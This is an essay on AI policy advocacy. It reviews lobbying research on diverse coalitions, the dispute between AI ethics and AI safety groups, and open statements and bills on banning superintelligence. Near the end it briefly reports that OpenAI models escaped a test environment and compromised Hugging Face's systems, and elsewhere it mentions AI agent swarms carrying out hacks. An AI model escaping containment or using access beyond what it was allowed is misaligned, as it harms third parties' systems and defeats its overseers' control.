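The most detailed figures come from Lorenz's dissertation *Prioritized Interests* (2017), part of which became an article in the *Journal of Politics*. The dissertation covers 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 on which at least one organisation took a public position. Congressional committees never take up most bills. Lorenz studied which of the 4,757 they did take up, either by holding a markup (a session to amend the bill) or by reporting the bill to the full chamber.

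Lorenz measured diversity by sorting organisations into 430 industries and causes, counting how many of these appeared on each side, and subtracting the opponents' count from the supporters'. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. When this net count rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, a difference of about 18 industries and causes, the predicted chance of committee action rose by 9.3 percentage points. For a similar rise in the net number of supporting organisations, about 43, the predicted chance fell by 10.8 points.

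Campaign contributions from political action committees made no statistically detectable difference. These committees can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so the result is weak evidence about super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts.

Lorenz's main model implies that adding a supporter often doesn't hurt a bill's chances of committee action, even though a larger lead for supporters lowers them. One more supporter changes three things in the model. The supporters' numerical lead grows by one, which lowers the log odds of committee action by 0.0163. The total number of groups lobbying on the bill also grows by one, which raises the log odds by 0.0219. Finally, the two sides become either more evenly matched or less so, and each step towards an even match raises the log odds by 0.0181.

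If supporters already outnumber opponents, another one makes the match less even, and the sum is −0.0163 + 0.0219 − 0.0181 = −0.0125. If supporters are outnumbered, the last term becomes positive and the sum is 0.0237. A supporter from a new industry or cause adds a further 0.0331 in either case. Converted into percentages, the changes in the odds are:

| Position before the new supporter joins | Supporter from a field already represented | Supporter from a new field |
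|---|---|---|
| Supporters outnumber opponents | −1.2% | +2.1% |
| Opponents outnumber supporters | +2.4% | +5.8% |

Ten more AI research nonprofits would therefore cut the odds by about 12 percent if the bill's supporters already outnumbered its opponents and included other groups of that kind. Ten supporters from ten new fields would raise the odds by about 23 percent. If the bill's supporters were outnumbered, almost any additional supporter would help.

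These are associations, and a bill's content could produce them on its own. A mild bill attracts many kinds of supporters and is also easy for a committee chair to bring up. Industries may also declare their support after they see a bill moving. Lorenz controls for the total number of groups lobbying, but must still assume that groups joining late don't systematically add new fields to the supporters' side. The data come from MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks bills that advance or make the news, so they leave out most obscure bills. Lorenz expects this omission to make the estimated effects too small.

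Lorenz's explanation is that chairs have limited time and use diverse support to judge which bills can survive the rest of the process. Consistent with this, diversity mattered more for bills sponsored by the majority party, which have a real chance to begin with, and under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy a wider range of people.

In *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, written for LegBranch, Lorenz applied the idea to two Republican bills from the 2017–2018 Congress. The health care bill, which failed, had much more diverse opponents than supporters. The tax bill, which passed, had fewer organisations for it than against it, but its supporters were more diverse. Two bills don't prove much, but one of the periods of divided government in Lorenz's data, 2007 and 2008, had a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, as Washington will again from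 January 2027.

### Evidence from federal agencies

After Congress passes a law, agencies often write the detailed rules. They must invite public comments on each draft and respond to them, and groups can sign comments together. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, compared such joint comments with the final text of nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Interviewed about an earlier version of the work for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar described using plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a comment shared with the final rule.

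Agencies favoured coalitions made up of different kinds of organisation, such as Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union. They showed no such preference for bipartisan coalitions, such as the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association. Dwidar thinks coalitions of different kinds of organisation pool more information and gain credibility by bridging their differences. Shared phrases are a precise measure of influence, but they miss cases where a coalition persuades an agency to delete something, and they may include wording the agency would have chosen anyway.

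The result on bipartisanship is awkward for AI campaigns that take pride in uniting left and right. It concerns agency officials, who don't need sixty Senate votes, so it may not apply to Congress. But Lorenz's measure doesn't directly capture ideology, so his results are not evidence that a left-right alliance does better in Congress than an equally varied alliance from one side.

Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence over rules that attracted little attention. This finding is about coalitions in general, while Junk compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones, so the two conflict only if diversity itself helps on such issues. That may depend on whether the coalition is lobbying agency officials or elected politicians.

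Larger and better-funded coalitions did better with agencies too. Dwidar studied groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor in a separate paper, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021). She found that working in a coalition did not by itself give these groups more influence on behalf of their most disadvantaged constituents, but coalitions with diverse members and more money did have more influence.

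None of these studies is about AI, and it isn't obvious which AI groups would make a coalition diverse. *The Logic of Brokerage* (2025) points out that research on coalitions has concentrated on like-minded partners. AI safety and AI ethics groups often see each other as rivals, but a committee chair may see them as two kinds of technology nonprofit. Support from a nurses' union or a farmers' association would probably do more to convince the chair that a bill had broad support.

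### Bootleggers and Baptists

Agreement between unlikely allies can also mean that their policy will harm somebody outside the alliance. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. Although the two groups never had to meet, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could reward them for it.

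Under Lorenz's method, they would count as two separate interests. But a legislator could not conclude from their agreement that everyone was content, because it would leave out the shopkeepers and their customers.

Commercial allies can also affect which version of a rule passes. In the 1970s, American environmentalists wanted cleaner power stations. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the East backed a version of the law that in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if the plants burned cleaner coal from the West. The scrubbers reduced pollution, but the requirement took away much of western coal's advantage and cost more than simply limiting emissions would have.

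The Tech Right makes a similar charge when it calls AI safety a pretext. One way to check the charge is to see who would bear a rule's costs. An expensive licence for every developer would suit the largest companies, whereas the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold places duties on the biggest developers and spares small ones. The bill's original clause barring states from adding duties is more suspect, because the companies the bill covers would gain from a single set of rules.

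### How large a coalition needs to be

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winning coalitions tend to be no larger than necessary. Winners must share what they win, and any member beyond the number needed takes a share without contributing to the victory. Suppose 51 of 100 legislators can pass a budget worth a total of 100 to those who vote for it. A coalition of 51 gets about 1.96 each, while a coalition of 80 gets 1.25 each, so the 51 have a reason to keep the others out.

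Riker derived this for contests in which one side gains only what the other loses, members can pay each other for support, and everyone knows how many votes are needed. Lobbying often meets none of these conditions. If an audit law prevents an accident, a union that supported it benefits without taking anything from a parents' group that also supported it. Organisers also rarely know the exact vote count, so they recruit extra supporters in case they need them.

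Riker's argument applies better to things that do run out, such as lawmakers' attention and room in a bill for one more contested clause. An ally uses up some of these if it wants its own clause in the bill, but very little if it only wants the bill to pass. The argument applies least to a blocking coalition, because its members have no bill to divide among themselves.

Riker was also counting votes, and advocacy groups have none in Congress. A group can change the count by persuading a legislator who would otherwise vote no. In the new Senate, a church network that can win over the four Republicans needed to overcome a filibuster helps more than a dozen organisations with influence only among Democrats. Overriding a veto would take many more Republicans, so the size of the smallest winning coalition depends partly on what Trump is willing to sign.

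## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety advocates

AI safety and AI ethics groups have mostly declined to be allies, although the reasoning of the last two sections suggests they should be. Both want governments to restrain the same handful of companies, and both have far less money than the industry. An exchange in the spring of 2023 made their reasons for not allying clear.

### The pause letter and the reply

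In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, objected to a race to build systems that nobody could reliably understand or control. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause. They also asked for audits, liability for harm and watermarks on AI-generated media.

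The letter's evidence included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The paper warned that large language models absorb the prejudices in their training data and string words together without understanding them. Two of its authors lost their jobs at Google during a dispute over the paper.

Within days, the listed authors published a reply. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas count this among the most deeply felt criticisms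 of the letter, and say the exchange brought the tensions between the two communities to wider attention.

These critics agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks. They did not support the letter, mainly because they thought its account of the danger was false and useful to the industry.

AI safety advocates have their own complaints. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the "scoping argument", which holds that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to translate into changes to a model or its training. A deeper complaint is about scale. As the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch summarises the reasoning, a real possibility of human extinction dwarfs every other problem, and people must prevent it in advance because they could not react in time. Anyone who believes this will regard time spent on biased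 loan decisions as wasted, so each side can accuse the other of causing a distraction.

### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is usually that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harm that AI does now. After scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, an essay in the magazine Noema warned that the focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until the speculative risks are dealt with.

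Some critics also claim that companies talk about extinction as a distraction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives good reasons to reject this. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and researchers without a stake in the companies share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more. But a sincere warning can still crowd out other concerns. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold roughly this view, considering the warnings sincere but mistaken and bad for safety.

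The warnings could crowd out other issues by competing for public concern, news coverage, money or legislators' time, and the evidence differs a good deal between these.

Public concern is the part of this dispute that has been tested most directly. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

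This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, on which people have a fixed stock of worry. It is much less informative about institutions. Someone filling in a survey can rate every risk highly, but a foundation with $10 million to give has less left for other causes each time it funds one, and a committee that spends three of its ten days of hearings on superintelligence has seven left for everything else. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

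Evidence from news coverage looks worse for the AI safety side. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two events of 2026. Over the summer, swarms of AI agents carried out hacks that alarmed the AI safety community but got only a few headlines. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, which got orders of magnitude more coverage. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender complained that reporters treated people in the industry as the experts and critics as mere sceptics.

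The comparison shows that extinction makes a better story, but not that it displaces coverage of other harms, since the hacks had failed to attract much coverage weeks before Coxon resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation is that hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people. They also cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of Americans name AI or technology as the country's most important problem. With so little attention on the subject, a frightening story might draw readers to the other harms as easily as it draws them away.

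In the dispute over funding, AlgorithmWatch points to OpenAI's grants since 2023 for technical research on keeping superhuman systems safe. The sums going to AI safety are large, but critics would still need to show that AI ethics groups would otherwise have received some of that money. A donor moved by extinction risk might well have given to pandemic prevention instead. The label "AI safety" can also mislead. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports on a review of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers, of which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. A better test would be whether foundations that fund both kinds of work gave less to work on present harms after 2023.

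Legislators' time is the hardest to judge, because the total isn't fixed. If warnings of extinction persuade a committee chair to hold fifteen days of hearings on AI rather than ten, discrimination and surveillance might get more time, even with five days spent on superintelligence. If the chair sticks to ten, those issues get less. Survey experiments on the public can't show which happens.

### How separate the two communities are

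Roytburg and Miller measured the divide among researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields, with 609 that used the vocabulary of both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers.

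Roytburg and Miller calculated that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group, either AI safety or AI ethics. Links between the groups were also longer than chance would predict. They found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the group labels at random.

The study's most dramatic claim is that the connection between AI ethics and AI safety depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration is typical of co-authorship networks, where a few people write with many others. The study also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work. About half of the 4,564 authors counted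 as mixed, but one keyword from the other field in one paper was enough to qualify.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can work separately without being hostile to each other. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from the two fields and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Those with technical backgrounds tended to collaborate less across disciplines and to value research with human subjects less. Someone who tests models with automated benchmarks and someone who interviews benefit claimants may never write a paper together, even if they support the same bill. Most participants were recruited through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the gap may be larger in the wider research community.

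*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how AI ethics and AI safety advocates engage with each other. It distinguishes four forms of engagement and uses a language model to sort 3,536 papers among them.

| Form | What each side does | What it can gain | What it risks | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Tries to discredit the other | Brings out hidden assumptions and shows whose evidence counts | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
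| Disengagement | Leaves the other's concerns alone | Time for its own work, and shelter from political quarrels | Stereotypes that nobody corrects | 3,373 |
| Coexistence | Shares venues and divides up the subject | A united front towards regulators | Neglect of problems that belong to both fields | 72 |
| Bridging | Maps disagreements and works jointly on shared problems | Common tests, standards or proposals | Independent lines of research that lose their edge | 59 |

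Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers. This figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field. A paper on error rates in facial recognition has no particular reason to discuss extinction. The rarer forms are more informative, with ethics papers more prone to confrontation and safety papers to coexistence and bridging. This fits a dispute in which ethics advocates think safety advocates are doing damage, while safety advocates mostly think their critics have the wrong priorities.

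Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend bridging the two fields, but only on research problems, and leave open whether the communities or their worldviews could or should come together. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance, and could work on these together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's third form, coexistence, is probably more relevant to lobbying, since groups in most coalitions present a united front and leave their deeper disagreements alone.

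### The case for a shared fight

Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from the debate over solar geoengineering, argued in 2023 that the two sides should form a political alliance without settling their scientific dispute. He reasoned that the same people need to be restrained whichever side is right, because a few companies make decisions that affect everyone, with hardly any outside control. If their models are unreliable text generators, the companies are putting them in charge of things they shouldn't run, and if the models are close to superintelligence, the companies are risking everyone's lives.

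Futerman therefore sees three common interests: slowing or halting the research, reducing the hype around it, and getting the public and governments to look harder at whether anyone should build such systems. Both sides can also use the same tools, since competition law, liability for what models produce, copyright suits and control over computing power would all constrain the companies, whatever a campaigner's motive. He thinks AI ethics groups have been better at understanding corporate power and deflating hype, while AI safety groups bring urgency and a habit of stopping problems at the source. He cites as precedents the coalitions that held back geoengineering and, in some regions, genetically modified crops.

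He didn't propose a merger. Each group would keep its own work, and some members of each would campaign together.

Readers who replied to Futerman thought the shared interest was smaller than it looks. One imagined an AI safety group and an AI ethics group that both want companies to test their models but would disagree strongly about which tests. A defender of the essay answered that each group could run its own tests, and that both would gain from more money and demand for testing. That works for research, but a statute has to specify which tests are compulsory and what happens to a company that fails. Thresholds raise the same difficulty, because the program a bank uses to score loan applications is far below the size at which the FRONTIER Act would apply.

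Another reader disputed the claim that the two pictures of AI lead to the same politics. If superintelligence is not a threat, the reader argued, the expected harm from AI is much smaller, and the benefits may outweigh it. Wind farms harm wildlife, but few people conclude that nobody should build them. On this view, someone worried only about biased or shoddy systems should want to fix them and has little reason to halt the research. Futerman replied that he was addressing people who already think the current path is too dangerous, whatever their reason. That is a fair answer, though it makes the alliance smaller. Many people in AI ethics want to slow the companies down, but those who mainly want better products and a right to compensation have less reason to join.

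The remaining objection is that groups in a broad alliance may stop saying things their allies would find strange or offensive, and then reason worse because nobody says them. The reply was that allies also bring knowledge, so the effect on a group's thinking could go either way. Both points seem right, but some groups would have to hold back more than others. If Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues on "Stochastic Parrots" had signed the pause letter because it called for watermarking, they could hardly have gone on to call its central fear imaginary, which was what they most wanted to say. An AI safety group that joined a campaign on discrimination would probably give up less, since few of its members deny that discrimination happens.

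### How large a tent

One way to bring the sides together is to widen the meaning of "AI safety" to cover both. Kasirzadeh favours something like this, arguing that an agenda built on measurable failures would make coalitions easier because experts in security, ethics and engineering would all see their knowledge recognised. Lawmakers would also not need to rule on superintelligence.

Prominent people on the safety side have resisted broadening the term "AI safety". *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants different names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair because they are different problems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter a year earlier, also preferred more precise terms. Some in the industry feared that conservatives would come to see "safety"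 as another word for "woke AI". That concern carries some weight because a bill needs Republican votes in the Senate, but groups can do without a shared label more easily than any other part of an alliance.

Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that any mass movement suits AI safety. The policies that would reduce catastrophic risk keep changing, for example as Chinese models catch up or as developers shift computing power from training models to running them, and large movements are bad at changing their demands to match. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues instead that AI safety advocates have kept the public out for too long and may have to give up some control over their message to gain its support. Both could be right about the facts, since a bigger movement probably is harder to steer. They disagree about whether a small, well-informed group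 can win without a mass movement.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the dispute in October 2026, after the uproar over Coxon. They reject the AI safety movement's central claim, but they agree that societies spend far too little on rare disasters and credit the movement for pressing the point. In 2019 an international panel estimated that adequate preparation for a pandemic would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries, and even after Covid governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. They consider the situation in cybersecurity even worse. But they object when AI safety advocates treat such dangers as problems to solve by aligning the models, or giving them the right goals, because they think AI amplifies existing weaknesses.

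Kapoor and Narayanan turned this into a programme the following month with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to sweep every institution aside and people who want to protect institutions as they are. They put many AI executives in the first group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. The three prioritise resilience, which they call the most neglected defence.

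Groups that disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can form fairly broad coalitions on some questions and almost none on others. An AI safety group, a hospital association and a sceptic about superintelligence could all lobby for better network defences or pandemic monitoring without having to say how likely extinction is. They could not write a joint demand for a pause, because the case for a pause depends on that likelihood.

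## Broad joint statements and single-issue campaigns

Groups that could never draft a bill together can often sign the same statement, but a statement that almost anyone will sign commits its signatories to very little. To gauge the commitment, it helps to ask which later positions a signature would make awkward. Someone who signs a call for "responsible AI" can still support or oppose any bill. Fewer people will sign a call to ban training above a fixed amount of computing power, because it leaves them far fewer positions they can comfortably take later.

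Adding demands also reduces the number of signatories. If 95 percent of likely signatories can accept each clause, and their objections to different clauses are unrelated, only about 18 percent (0.95³³) will sign a text with 33 clauses. Real losses are probably smaller, because people tend to overlook a clause they dislike in a text they mostly like. A clause can also attract signatories. For example, a union with no view on superintelligence may sign because of a line about jobs.

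### Three statements compared

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make it easier to talk about the worst risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge requires people to share an opinion and also to know that the others share it.

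Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence 2023 Statement on AI Risk. It did not require the executives to give anything up. People can agree with it whether they think careful companies should build superintelligence before careless ones do or that nobody should build it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, released the more demanding *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The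 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

This time, none of the heads of American frontier AI companies signed, although Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute recounts in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he personally invited them all. He had wanted a text that separated people who would race to superintelligence from those who would not, so he counts the executives' absence as a success. The added conditions also put off some sympathetic people. One reader who had signed the 2023 statement would happily have signed the new one if it had required only scientific consensus, but objected to requiring public support because the public had once opposed the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws.

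*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. Its clause on superintelligence closely follows the 2025 statement, but requires scientists to agree only that superintelligence "can" be safe, not that it "will" be. Other principles would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-generated content and make some executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. The drafters worked in in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify the text, according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026).

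The Declaration's main achievement is the range of organisations that endorsed it. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, Humans First and several parents' groups, alongside AI safety groups. The length of the list is less significant, because some organisations appear twice and the signatories also include a travel website and a river club.

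A long text can also commit its signatories less than a short one. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the Declaration but noted in writing that the provisions on liability and competition would need "elaboration" before becoming policy. Because the Declaration has 33 principles, a signatory can campaign for only the ones it likes. The 2025 statement makes only one demand, so a signatory who dislikes it has nothing else in the statement to support.

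| | Extinction statement (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence | One sentence with two conditions | 33 principles |
| Demand | None in particular | Prohibit superintelligence until both conditions hold | The same prohibition, plus rules on children, labelling, monopoly, liability and more |
| Distinctive signatories | Heads of the leading AI companies | Scientists and public figures from left and right | Unions, churches and parents' groups |
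| What a signatory can still do | Build superintelligence | Oppose any particular bill as badly drafted | Choose which principles to push for |

The organisers of the Declaration also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72 percent wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. If those figures are right, adding child protection to a ban does little to win over voters, who already support both. The addition matters more to organisations, which need a reason connected to their own work to join. But a poll that a campaign publishes about its own principles is weak evidence of how voters would react once opponents had made their case.

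Signatories have little control over how others use their names. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, heads its website *Superintelligent AI* with a claim that top experts consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", and asks visitors to help prohibit superintelligence. The headline echoes the 2023 statement, but that statement only lists the two risks together, and several of its best-known signatories have declined to support a prohibition. The 2025 statement is better suited to this use. Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, cited it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* when arguing that Britain should lead an international pause. The Future of Life Institute uses the Declaration to recruit supporters for Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million that began in five American states.

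### How an ambiguous word holds an alliance together

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, coined the term "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over about ten years, Critch had asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". Their answers fell into 17 types, including introspection, being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and sensing where one's limbs are. Most were surprised by the others' answers. They could still all agree that consciousness was valuable, because each used the word for whatever inner experience they valued.

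Critch took few notes and reported the results from memory, and readers criticised the method, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common such confusion is. But the mechanism doesn't depend on them. The more concepts a word covers, the more people can support a claim that uses it, so the confusion helps the alliance grow. A precise definition could split the members into factions, so they resist definitions, deliberately or out of habit, and the alliances that resist them most effectively last longest.

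Critch suggested "safety", "fairness" and "alignment" as other possible examples, without arguing the point. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes, from the viewpoint of people worried about extinction, how groups with other concerns adopted the name "AI safety" for its prestige, and how its original users gave it up to avoid misunderstanding.

Tegmark deliberately left "superintelligence" loosely defined in the 2025 statement. He argues that lawyers can work out definitions once there is political will for a ban, just as experts settled who counts as a child after people had agreed to outlaw child pornography. An OpenAI employee replied that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, or on how to tell work on it from work on AI in general, and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark's comparison is weaker than it looks, because people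 who disagreed about borderline cases of child pornography could still point to clear ones, while nobody can yet point to a clear case of superintelligence.

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can circumvent, displace or disable human authorities. The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence differently, as AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that was superb at hacking but mediocre at everything else might fall under the bill without meeting the institute's description.

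This could affect existing systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Under Sobel's bill, somebody would have to decide whether models like these already had the forbidden capability. A person who signed the 2025 statement with a hypothetical machine in mind might not support banning a model that already exists.

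In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, gives yet another definition of superintelligence: swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, scientists can never agree that it is controllable, and the 2025 statement's temporary prohibition becomes permanent. The statement's signatories include people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe. A definition like Miotti's would implicitly settle their disagreement in favour of the first group.

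Bills with the same slogan can also restrict very different things. Miotti says ControlAI's draft for Congress would ban superintelligence but leave other AI development alone. The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would combine a ban on superintelligence with a moratorium on AI development more generally until the United States has safety rules. Miotti cites the act as a sign of momentum, but a signatory who likes ordinary AI could reasonably support ControlAI's draft and oppose the Sanders and Casar bill.

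Enforcement may divide the signatories further. Most serious proposals for stopping superintelligence need international limits on computing power. Some AI safety advocates doubt that nationalists who want the United States to leave the United Nations would accept such limits in an agreement with China. Others welcome anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, whatever the reason, and point out that allies don't have to agree about everything. Allies can sign a joint statement despite such disagreements, but a treaty on superintelligence would have to include China.

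### The argument over big-tent protests

AI safety advocates had a similar argument in February 2026 about marching with other groups. In his running forum thread, *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, the director of the protest group PauseAI UK announced a march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms. Miller wrote that most people in AI safety liked the idea of a broad protest until they had to join one with groups that didn't emphasise extinction. To keep PauseAI's message clear, he had arranged for it to have its own branding, sign-up page and demands.

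One reader worried that conflationary alliances would backfire. Another argued against joining them, saying that AI safety advocates mainly have a communication problem because people hear "superintelligence" and picture a better chatbot, and that talking about present harms makes this worse. This second reader thought that only radical measures would help much, such as forbidding individuals to own more than eight specialised AI chips or negotiating an international pause with China, and that politicians would consider such measures only if they understood the danger accurately. The reader would have felt differently if a good and politically realistic policy already existed and only needed more supporters.

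Miller replied that most people he had asked thought other worries about AI could strengthen support for shared policy goals. The disagreement depends partly on which policy a campaign demands. Extra supporters are useful for a modest law that already has a sponsor, even if they misunderstand superintelligence. But someone who joined a campaign for a global halt because of data centers may leave as soon as the drawbacks of a halt become clear.

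The march took place in London on 28 February. It drew about 300 people at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. The speakers covered a wide range of subjects, and one speaker, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, hardly mentioned AI.

*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a participant who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise welcomes AI. They felt that general hostility to big technology companies had overshadowed the risk of extinction, and would probably not return for a march with a co-organiser they disliked. At an assembly afterwards, one table reported that the thing they could all agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that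 the march was for journalists and the public, most of whom had never thought much about superintelligence, and that it had diluted the message little.

The two sides disagree about who attended the march. *One Year of PauseAI UK* says PauseAI and Pull the Plug were equally represented, whereas another participant, working from sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Neither figure would settle the argument, because it is about what onlookers and readers remembered. PauseAI's precise demand may not have helped people remember its message. The march was meant to get Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to support a pause in principle, and Transformer has observed that such hedged demands can rally only so many people.

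### One demand and nothing else

A group can also build a broad alliance by stating one demand in full and taking no position on anything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, takes this approach. For most of its history MIRI did technical research on how to make advanced AI safe, but it came to think this research would not succeed in time and turned to persuading the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

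On the book's website, *Keep the Coalition Large* responds to people who want MIRI to adopt a simple "anti-AI" message by also opposing AI art or robotic weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares decline because they want allies with every view on AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. They think their coalition would collapse if members refused to work with anyone who disagreed on these issues, or if joining meant accepting a long list of other demands. They take as their model the Cold War cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, which saw each other as terrible threats but still set up a direct line between their capitals and worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons.

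MIRI's coalition of supporters is broad because it asks them to agree on only one demand, though a very large one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's governance team, propose an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Since the parties would not trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification. People could keep using current AI models. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to military alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

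The Cold War comparison supports cooperation between rivals, but it doesn't fit the whole plan. The American and Soviet governments already believed that nuclear war would be a disaster, whereas MIRI first has to convince governments that superintelligence would be one. Meanwhile, a potential ally who cares about children or jobs has no particular reason to listen.

Groups with a single demand also sign broad texts. ControlAI endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as did MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, although it combines a prohibition on superintelligence with 32 other principles. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's advice, but it probably does little harm, because nobody has to accept the Declaration before working with MIRI on a ban. A supporter who dislikes the Declaration's clauses on liability can ignore them.

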